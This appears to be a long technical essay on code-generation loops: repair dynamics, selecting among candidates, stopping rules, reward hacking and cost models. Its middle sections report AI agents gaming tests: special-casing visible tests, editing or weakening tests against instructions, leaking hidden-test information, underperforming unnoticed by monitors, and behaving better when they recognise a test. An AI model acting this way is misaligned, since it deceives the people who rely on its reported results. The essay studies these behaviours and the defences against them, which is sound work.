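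In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that more attempts can make results worse when the evaluator accepts wrong programs. They had models attempt each HumanEval exercise 200 times, with the original tests as the evaluator, and used a much larger test suite to check which accepted programs were correct. Correct code earned one point and wrong code lost up to eight. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though there was no penalty for making more. It could be zero for a weak model if the penalty for wrong code was high. Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

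In the example with easy and impossible tasks, a program accepted on the third attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. A team should therefore stop after two attempts if it thinks wrong code does as much harm as correct code does good.

On three code benchmarks, Iyengar found that tests accepted a larger share of wrong programs when the generator was more capable. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because a more capable generator also writes fewer wrong programs. But a team can't assume that $f$ measured with one model will hold for the next.

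The evaluator's mistakes also repeat. A third of the wrong answers in one mathematics set fooled at least six of eight model judges, according to Iyengar, and a majority vote can make such errors worse. Suppose a third of wrong answers each fool a judge 80% of the time, the rest never do, and a judge accepts correct answers 90% of the time. One verdict accepts 27% of the wrong answers, and a majority of three accepts 30%, a relative increase of 12%. Acceptance of correct answers rises by only 8%, from 90% to 97%, so a slightly larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. Iyengar found that with real judges, acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers than for correct ones on the mathematics set, but not on a set of hard science questions.

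### A model of repair

Most generator-evaluator loops send the latest version back with criticism instead of starting again. A revision can fix a wrong program or break a correct one. Suppose each round fixes wrong code with probability $r$ and breaks correct code with probability $b$. If a share $x$ of the programs is correct before the round, the share afterwards is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x(1-b) + (1-x)r$$

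The share stops changing when a round breaks as many programs as it fixes, which happens at

$$x = \frac{r}{r+b}$$

If each round fixes 30% of the incorrect programs and breaks 10% of the correct ones ($r = 0.3$, $b = 0.1$), the share of correct programs approaches 75%. Repeated rounds therefore help a generator that starts below 75% and hurt one that starts above it. A generator that starts with 40% of its programs correct reaches 54% after one round and 62% after two, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84% and then 80%.

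Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets, including HumanEval. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measurements, and artificially changing the starting accuracy didn't affect the final accuracy. The models only received the question again, without test results, so the experiment doesn't cover loops with an outside evaluator.

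The model assumes that $r$ stays constant. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same equations but gives each problem its own probabilities, which is more realistic. The loop then fixes the easily repaired programs first, so the average $r$ of the programs that are still wrong falls over the rounds.

### Self-correction with and without feedback

In 2023, Huang and colleagues warned that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Self-Refine's tiny gain on mathematics problems that same year is consistent with this. Results for newer models are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

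Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong arithmetic answers and broke 19% of its correct ones, which gives a limit of about 65%. Its accuracy started at 17% and rose to 43%. Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers to the reading questions and broke only 5% of its correct ones, so its limit was about 87%. But its accuracy started above that limit, at 89%, and fell by a point.

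Test results change this, partly because the harness can use them to decide when to leave the code alone. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair a failed program after seeing the error message. The share of tasks solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. This share could not fall, because a program left the loop as soon as it passed. The same tests supplied both the feedback and the final score, so false acceptances were impossible by definition.

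Most of the improvement came early. Llama 4 Scout initially failed 40 HumanEval tasks. It repaired 15 of them (38%) in the first round but only 1 of the remaining 18 (6%) in the fourth, so $r$ was far from constant. Success also varied with the kind of error. Across the models, repair succeeded for about 77% of undefined-name errors, compared with about 45% of wrong results, which don't show where the fault is as an undefined-name message does.

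*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) shows that repeated rounds can make code worse if the loop keeps revising programs that already pass. A small Qwen model wrote the programs and a small Llama model revised them. The first drafts solved 69 of 164 HumanEval tasks. When the harness returned passing code immediately, the total rose to 91 after one round and 99 after three. When it sent every program for revision, each round broke more programs than it fixed, and the Llama model broke 43 of the 69 that had been correct. A model specialised in code did better but still broke 19 of 132 correct programs.

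The loop can break correct code when the evaluator wrongly rejects it and sends it for revision. If the evaluator rejects 10% of correct programs and the reviser breaks 62% of the correct programs it receives, one round would break about 6% of all correct programs. At the 36% false rejection rate that Jin and Chen measured for one model judge, one round would break about 22%. Both figures would be lower with a stronger reviser.

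### Repair against fresh attempts

Improvement after several rounds doesn't show that the feedback helped, because the generator also had more attempts and might have done as well by starting again. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair with starting again, using equal numbers of samples, and found that repair was often no better, especially with small budgets. The variety of the first drafts mattered more than the variety of the repairs.

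Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effects of seeing the failed program and seeing the test results. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder got up to eight retries on 378 Python tasks. One group of retries repeated the original request. The others added the failed program with a bare notice of failure, with the test output, or with the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault in words first. These are the shares of tasks solved:

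| Model size | Fresh attempt | Failure notice | Test output | Output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Fresh attempts were best for the two smaller models and about as good as the best alternative for the largest. Test output made no significant difference compared with the bare notice. Retrying with test output appeared to gain the smallest model 12.2 points over no retries, so an experiment without fresh attempts would have suggested that the test output helped.

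Verma attributes the result to anchoring. A model given its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started from scratch. The penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, and this pattern also held in a second model family. That makes sense because a good failed draft needs fewer changes.

The larger models Arimbur tested generally solved more problems by repairing failed code than by making fresh attempts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of HumanEval with up to four repairs and 90.9% with five fresh attempts. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair, Qwen3 32B did equally well with both, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts. The two procedures used different randomness settings, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but repair stopped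 once the code passed, while the fresh attempts apparently continued to five on every task. A real loop would stop at the first passing solution with either method.

A harness can also combine repair with fresh starts. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found that most models lost 60–80% of their ability to repair code within two or three attempts. They then cleared the conversation and started again once a model's success rate had dropped by a chosen amount, keeping the total at six attempts. Restarting after an 80% drop helped all nine models, although some solved only about one more task. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6% to 81.7%.

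None of these comparisons uses the best current models, and nearly all the tasks are short functions, which are quick to write again. Starting over on an application like Rajasekaran's music program would discard two hours of mostly working code. Rewriting only the feature that keeps failing seems more sensible there, though these experiments don't test it.

### What different kinds of feedback add

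Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, measured how much each kind of feedback adds. Their tool repairs Java code in five loops. It fixes compiler errors, failures in the supplied tests, and warnings from a program that looks for common coding faults. It then generates new tests and uses mutation analysis to strengthen them. GPT-4o-mini attempted 164 tasks ten times each, with hidden tests for the final score:

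| Stage completed | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| First draft | 71.65% |
| Compiler errors | 76.40% |
| Supplied tests | 79.51% |
| Coding warnings | 79.57% |
| Tests written by the model | 80.55% |
| Tests from EvoSuite | 80.85% |

More than half the gain came from making the code compile. Tests from EvoSuite, an older test generator, added almost nothing, as one would expect. They record what the program already does, so they pass even if the program is wrong.

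The share of tasks solved in at least one of the ten runs rose from 76.22% to 90.24%. Added randomness could explain part of this gain, which Ravi and colleagues present as feedback amplifying the benefit of extra samples. The first drafts used a setting with almost no randomness, so ten of them were little better than one, while the loops added randomness when errors persisted. A fairer comparison would have given the first drafts more randomness and as many model calls as the loops used.

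Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CommBench*, tested newer models on 101 tasks that involve moving data between graphics processors. After each round, the generator received compiler errors, crashes or speed measurements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20 tasks in the first round and 42 by the fifth. But it solved none of the tasks that used the specialised library MSCCL++ and only 4% of those that used another, ThunderKittens. Ma and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge of the libraries. An error message can show that a call is wrong without showing the correct one, so documentation would probably help more than another round in such cases.

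### Choosing among finished candidates

A harness can also let the generator finish several programs and then choose one. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes such an experiment, first published in *R2E-Gym* (2025). An agent produced 26 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and an evaluator tried to pick a correct one. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks, and at least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4%.

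One evaluator wrote ten tests for each task, ran them on every candidate patch and scored each patch by the number it passed. Patches that broke more of the project's existing tests than others did scored zero. The patches this evaluator chose solved 43.7% of the tasks. Another evaluator, a model that read only the issue, the record of the agent's work and the patch, chose patches that solved 42.8%. With both evaluators, the share of tasks solved stopped rising after about ten candidates.

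The test-based evaluator left many patches tied because, for most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests could distinguish the best correct patch from the best wrong one. The evaluator that read the patch and the agent's record of its work gave finer scores, but it gave too much weight to the agent's confident remarks about that work. The record also contained useful information, since this evaluator's result fell to 37.6% when Jain removed the record and left only the patch.

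The combined evaluator first kept the patches that the reading model rated highest. It then ranked those by the number of tests they passed and used the reading model's scores to break ties. Selecting patches this way solved 51.0% of the problems, which recovered a little over half of the 30 percentage points between a single attempt and perfect selection. Either evaluator alone recovered less than a third.

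Later evaluators that read code without running it seem to be better. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model that predicted a detailed test report without running anything raised the result on the same benchmark from 55.0% to 68.2% with eight candidates. Two earlier reading evaluators reached about 59.5% on the same patches. Adding real tests might help less with the newer model, though *SWE-World* doesn't measure this.

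### When to stop and which version to keep

The loop can stop when a reliable evaluator passes the code. Without such a pass, the harness needs a limit on rounds, and the useful number in experiments ranges from two to more than five. For Arimbur's short functions, two repairs gave most of the gain. In *ATLAS* (2026), which reconstructs a compiler's internal code from finished programs, the share of reconstructions that ran correctly rose from 56.9% to 94.5% after five rounds, but only to 95.0% after seven. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025), which turns research papers into code, reports that results peaked at four rounds and fell slightly at the fifth.

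Vague feedback makes long runs worse. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that later rounds rarely fixed code that was still wrong after three or four vague requests for improvement. One model's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.

A fixed limit is easy to set, but a harness can also stop when progress stalls. *3DCodeVerse* (2026), a system that writes code for three-dimensional scenes, allows four refinement rounds and an hour of work. It stops earlier if every check has passed or a round changes no code. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied repairs to code that configures computer systems and found that in 28.5% of 5,968 cases, checks switched back and forth between passing and failing. It suggests stopping when the pass rate improves by less than half a point in two consecutive rounds. If the threshold is too high, the loop can stop too soon. On *CommBench*,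 for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only two tasks in its fourth round, then eight in its fifth.

An earlier version is often a better one to keep than the last. In the repair example with $r = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, a generator whose first version is correct 40% of the time has a correct latest version 72% of the time after five rounds. If the evaluator recognises correct code and the harness keeps it, the result is correct 90% of the time. Even Rajasekaran's web pages, which had no right answer, were sometimes better in the middle of a run than at the end.

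*EffiPair* (2026), a method for making programs faster, adds each revision to a pool and keeps the earlier versions, so a failed optimisation can't erase a good program. *3DCodeVerse* ranks its versions by score and puts the earlier one first in a tie. If the top two scores are very close, a model judge can choose the runner-up, but only if it prefers that version regardless of the order in which it sees the two.

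When scores vary by chance, the version with the highest score may just have been lucky. One of McAndrews's pipelines solved 99 tasks in a single run but averaged 94 over five runs. Scoring the leading versions again before choosing one would reduce this problem, though it would take a few more evaluations.

Iyengar proposes choosing the whole procedure in advance. A team runs a small sample of tasks with known answers, estimates the generator's and the evaluator's error rates, and calculates how many attempts, models and verdicts to use. In tests on mathematics, science and code, this came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one test. The sample has to resemble the real work, because easy tasks would make both the generator and extra attempts look better than they are.

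## Code that satisfies the evaluator but not the task

The corrected median function passed its two checks, but so would a function that returned 2 for [3, 1, 2], returned 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2], and crashed on every other list. Writing such a function would be gaming the evaluator, which means producing code that scores well without doing what the user asked for. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. Faulty tests and lenient judges also pass wrong code by accident, but a generator that games its evaluator exploits their errors.

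### Why keeping the best score can favour bad code

A harness that keeps the highest-scoring version may be keeping a good one or one the evaluator has overrated, and the score doesn't show which. The more versions it compares, the greater the chance that the evaluator has overrated one of them enough for it to outscore better ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. On the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version from the same run recognised each visible test program and, instead of compiling it, supplied an answer that the agent had worked out beforehand with GCC.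 This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure chose it over the real compiler.

Suppose that 2% of attempts are fakes like this one, that every other attempt scores the same as the real compiler, and that the harness keeps the version with the best visible score:

| Attempts compared | Chance that at least one is a fake | Average visible score | Average hidden score |
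|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 61% | 35% |
| 50 | 64% | 81% | 16% |
| 100 | 87% | 91% | 6% |

A developer who saw only the visible scores would conclude that longer searches produced better compilers.

An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern in programs for graphics processors. The agents could measure how fast each program ran on its own, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The gap between success on the first measure and success on the second grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The team calls this entire gap reward hacking, but its definition includes genuine speedups that did not make training faster.

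### Ways to pass without doing the task

A program special-cases a test when it recognises the test's input and handles it differently from other inputs. The fake compiler did this for every test, but a mostly genuine program can also do it for one test that is hard to pass. Other programs tamper with the check that compares results with expected answers, so that any result passes.

A generator can also delete tests, weaken them or replace the code that calculates the score. In one experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a test's requirement despite an instruction in capital letters not to modify the tests, and wrote in a comment that the new requirement made more sense. A harness can't treat every edit to the tests as cheating, because tests sometimes have to change along with the requirements.

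Some features look finished but don't work, such as the record button in Rajasekaran's music program, which switched on and off without recording anything. The button would pass a test that only checks whether it responds. The database programs in *SpecBench* had a less obvious version of this problem. One had separate code for each kind of query and passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces couldn't work together. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found such failures, which they don't consider deliberate, much more often than deliberate exploits.

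When the evaluator is a model, the generator can pass by giving a persuasive explanation. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database tool from relying on outdated setting names, but an altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent followed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", and a judge based on Claude Opus 4 accepted the explanation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent meant to mislead or had misunderstood the task.

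### Measured rates

The last example is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered tests to contradict the task description. A program could pass only by violating the description, so the experiment didn't need to establish intent. *ImpossibleBench* changed one expected answer in some tasks, and in others kept the right answer but added a test that required a different one. It included 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told not to modify them, and to stop and explain if they found a wrong test.

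GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer. On those with two conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer.

These figures measure how often a model cheats when it has no honest way to pass, so they don't apply to ordinary work. But developers do give agents impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed. A loop makes cheating more likely because it sends the generator back after every failure. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the tasks with conflicting tests rose from 33% to 38%.

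METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has found cheating on tasks that have honest solutions. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a varied set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and o3 cheated in every run of one of them. The model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have made it easier to exploit, but the problems are also harder, so METR couldn't isolate the cause. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the cheating in at least one case, where o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether its plan followed the user's intentions.

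A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR estimated the length of task, in human working hours, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

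*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects other high rates of reward hacking from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of METR tasks called MirrorCode. The coding-tool company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had copied a known fix rather than worked one out. Such copying is a serious problem for the benchmark but less of one for a company's own project, which usually has no published fix to copy.

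The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, it rated this behavior as severe in nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection.

### Whether newer models do it less

Newer Claude models generally cheat less on tests built to catch it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives its rates on impossible coding problems. A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. For later models, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used honeypots, tasks with a deliberately planted shortcut:

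| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Average over a set of honeypots | Opus 5.5: about 30% | Fable 5.2: about 10% |
| One honeypot | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% |
| The same, with a line saying that it is a benchmark of agent behaviour | Fable 5.1: 53% | Fable 5.2: 7% |

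Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, reports that the model cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model and was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution, since Fable 5.2 may behave better on honeypots partly because it recognises them. The added line could also work as a warning, and peralice describes the research as very tentative. But Fable 5.2 did exploit accidental scoring flaws in a benchmark task. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

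OpenAI's models don't show the same decline. GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate in *ImpossibleBench* on the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest in METR's tests. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but that gap also shrinks when a model writes better programs. METR warns that if future models appear to cheat much less, they may have become better at avoiding detection. Developers therefore can't yet rely on a newer model not to cheat, and have to protect the evaluator.

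### Defences and what they cost

Hiding the tests from the generator was the most effective defence Zhong and colleagues measured. It reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they had less to work from. A team can give the generator some tests and keep others for the final decision, although somebody has to write and maintain both sets. The hidden tests gradually lose their value if the loop keeps reporting their failures to the generator.

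Showing the generator more tests is not a reliable substitute for hidden tests. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. Hidden tests help only if they cover different things from the visible ones. On the same compiler task, Carlini's compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. The GCC test suite that guided its development didn't check for this.

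Hidden tests must also be inaccessible to the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests through its submissions. Rogero describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately leaves hidden tests and solutions where an agent can open them, and records whether it does. A team could do the same with decoy files, though an agent that ignores the decoys may still cheat in another way.

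In *ImpossibleBench*, agents with read-only test files did as well on the original tasks as those with full access, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less. Editing tests accounted for over 79% of the cheating by Claude models on the tasks with conflicting tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, and read-only files don't prevent special-casing. Read-only files also stop an agent from correcting a bad test, so it needs a way to report one. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1 improved much less. However, someone has to answer the requests, and performance on the original tasks fell slightly.

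Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. METR tried four such instructions on a task where o3 cheated in 80% of runs, and the cheating rates ranged from 70% to 95%, with only 20 runs for each instruction. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of contest problems with conflicting tests under the loosest instructions and on 1% under the strictest. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, while METR's gave it no acceptable way to give up on a hard task. The loosest *ImpossibleBench* instructions also told the agent to pass all the tests, so some of the 92% was arguably obedience.

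A judge that sees only the result can't be misled by the generator's explanations. Fable 5.2's explanations sometimes gave numbers that didn't match its code, but were convincing enough that peralice at first blamed the grader. However, withholding the record of the generator's work removes evidence that helped the judge in Jain's experiment. It would also make cheating harder to find when the generator describes its plans in its reasoning, as o3 often did. A harness could use one judge that sees only the result and another that searches the record for cheating.

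Several different judges catch more cheating than one does, but they also raise more false alarms. METR looked for cheating in a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases. The model found two others, and inspecting the scores turned up one more. Both methods also flagged so many runs with no cheating that people had to review the results.

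Model judges miss a larger share of cheating in larger projects. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86–89% of it on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. A second judge from the same family may not help much, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

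Asking the generator to review its own work is even less reliable. In the earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, self-review after every score improvement reduced reward hacking on the graphics programs from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

Human spot checks can find kinds of cheating that nobody anticipated, but they take time and expertise. If 2% of sessions contain serious cheating, a person who reads 50 at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one case, and may not recognise it. METR found far more cheating when it read every run of the suspect tasks than when it read only the high-scoring ones, because many attempts at cheating had failed. Random checks should therefore include rejected work. When a check finds a loophole in the scoring program, METR suggests fixing it rather than penalising the model in training, which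 can teach the model to cheat less visibly.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which makes access management and security software, has a team whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. Co-founder Justin McCarthy describes the three-person team, formed in July 2025, in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). People write specifications and test scenarios, and agents work until the results are good enough.

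The team's first tests didn't work well because the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that just returned "true". Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to the data that researchers hold back when they train a model. A model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user.

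To run the scenarios, the team built imitations of the outside services its software uses, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. This is expensive, and McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer.

The arrangement combines hidden tests with a judge that looks at behaviour rather than code. The evidence from *ImpossibleBench* supports hiding the scenarios from the generator, but McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores or defect counts, so readers can't tell how well the system works. The judge can still be too lenient, and the software could pass every scenario but fail in use if an imitation service behaves differently from the real one.

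Willison (2026) saw a demonstration before StrongDM published its account, and took the project seriously in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. He found the ban on human review the most interesting rule and asked how it could be sensible when models are so prone to "inhuman mistakes". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) is more critical, and objects that a security company treats human review as "an obstacle, not a safeguard".

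The objection is strong because security software must also refuse requests it shouldn't allow. A scenario in which an employee logs in and opens a document doesn't test whether a former employee could open it too. StrongDM can write scenarios for the attacks it thinks of, but Carlini's compiler passed a large test suite while accepting programs it should have rejected. A similar gap in access-control software could let an intruder in, and under StrongDM's rules no person reads the code before it ships.

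## What the loops cost

The published bills for building or porting one program range from $9 for Rajasekaran's single agent, or $200 with the full harness, to about $165,000 for the Rust port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. They all come from the same few parts. If a run takes $R$ rounds, it costs roughly

$$C = R\,(G + E + M) + H$$

$G$ and $E$ are the average costs per round of the generator's tokens and the evaluator's tokens. Each model's token cost is the number of tokens it reads times the input price, plus the number it writes times the output price. $M$ is the cost of the machines that run the program and its tests. $H$ is the cost of the people who write the task, supervise the run and review the result.

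### Why long conversations cost more

One round of an agent's work consists of many calls to the model. The model remembers nothing between calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again each time, including every file and test result so far. If the first call sends $s$ tokens and each later call adds $a$ more, then $n$ calls read a total of

$$ns + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each call adds 1,500 tokens to the input of every later call. Forty calls use 1.97 million input tokens in total, and 120 calls use 13.1 million, nearly seven times as many.

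Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the agents used over 1,000 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, mostly because of this re-reading. When they looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that re-read text was the largest expense in every phase, even though it had the lowest price per token.

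That low price comes from caching. The provider stores its processing of a conversation's unchanged beginning and charges less when the next call sends it again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input, and storing it for an hour costs twice as much. Reading it back costs 10% of the input price on most models and 5% on Claude Opus 5.5. A slow test suite can forfeit the discount if the five minutes run out before the agent's next call.

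Compaction and context resets reduce re-reading, but both add costs because the new context has to be processed from the start and the agent may need to look up what it has lost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agents made extra calls to recover it.

New conversations can also keep a search going. When *AgentGA* (2026) gave agents the whole allowance in one conversation, most declared the task complete after using a small part of it. Short tasks in new conversations, with an archive of earlier attempts, kept the search going. Agents in the study's control condition ran 4,007 scored experiments and used 3.48 billion tokens, for only about $74.

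### A worked example

Suppose a job takes three rounds, and each agent starts every round with a fresh context of 20,000 tokens. The generator makes 40 calls per round and each evaluator makes 20. Each call adds 1,500 tokens to the conversation, 500 of which the model writes.

The strong model is Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists it at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens read. The cheap model is Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The example assumes that saving text to the cache costs the usual 25% extra, and that reading it back with Haiku costs a tenth of the input price.

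| Generator | Evaluators | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | One Fable 5.2 | $8.93 | $67.32 |
| Fable 5.2 | Two Fable 5.2 | $11.96 | $84.96 |
| Fable 5.2 | One Haiku 5.5 | $5.94 | $49.90 |
| Fable 5.2 | Two Haiku 5.5 | $5.99 | $50.12 |
| Haiku 5.5 | One Haiku 5.5 | $0.17 | $0.84 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Two Haiku 5.5 | $0.22 | $1.06 |

In this example, caching affects the cost more than the number of evaluators does. It saves about 80%, compared with the "up to 90%" Anthropic advertises for Haiku 5.5, because output gets no discount and adding new text to the cache costs extra.

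Caching also changes how much fresh contexts save. If the Fable generator made all 120 calls in one conversation, its cost would rise from $49.68 to $107.28 without caching, but only from $5.89 to $6.97 with it. Running Haiku in one long conversation would also raise its price per token, because Anthropic charges five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens and this one would reach almost 200,000.

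A second evaluator costs more than the table shows if the code has to pass both. Two evaluators together reject more correct programs than one does, and each mistaken rejection starts another round, which costs about $4 with two Fable evaluators.

Machine time is usually cheap by comparison. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for a hosted agent session, so a two-hour run would add $0.16. That is negligible next to the cost of Fable's tokens but about equal to the cost of Haiku's. Half an hour of a developer's time at $100 an hour would add $50, which is more than any of the cached runs in the table cost. A cheap generator can therefore cost more overall if its work takes much longer to review.

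### The C compiler's bill

Carlini reports that the compiler project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The average session therefore used about a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens, and cost about $10. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, a rate card from May 2026, lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input would cost $10,000 and the output $3,500.

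The total of $13,500 is the right order of magnitude but about $6,500 below the real bill. This is odd, because caching should make the real bill lower than the full list price.

The most likely explanation is that the 2 billion figure leaves out most of the text that the agents re-read from the cache. Anthropic counts those tokens separately in its billing records. The published figures also give only 14 input tokens for each output token, which is very few for an agent. In the worked example, the generator reads 98 tokens for each token it writes, or about 4 if re-read text doesn't count. At JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, Agarwal and colleagues found that the typical call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

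If all 2 billion tokens were new text saved to the cache for five minutes at $6.25 per million, they would cost $12,500, or $16,000 with the output. The remaining $4,000 would pay for 8 billion cached tokens at $0.50 per million, which would raise the ratio of input to output to a more normal 71. But saving some of the text for an hour, at $10 per million, could also account for that $4,000. Carlini doesn't break down the input, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

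The $20,000 covers only the tokens. It leaves out Carlini's own time and the cost of producing the existing test suites and GCC.

### More attempts or more evaluation

A team with a fixed budget has to divide it between writing programs and checking them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off on mathematics and science problems. Their cost formula is

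$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

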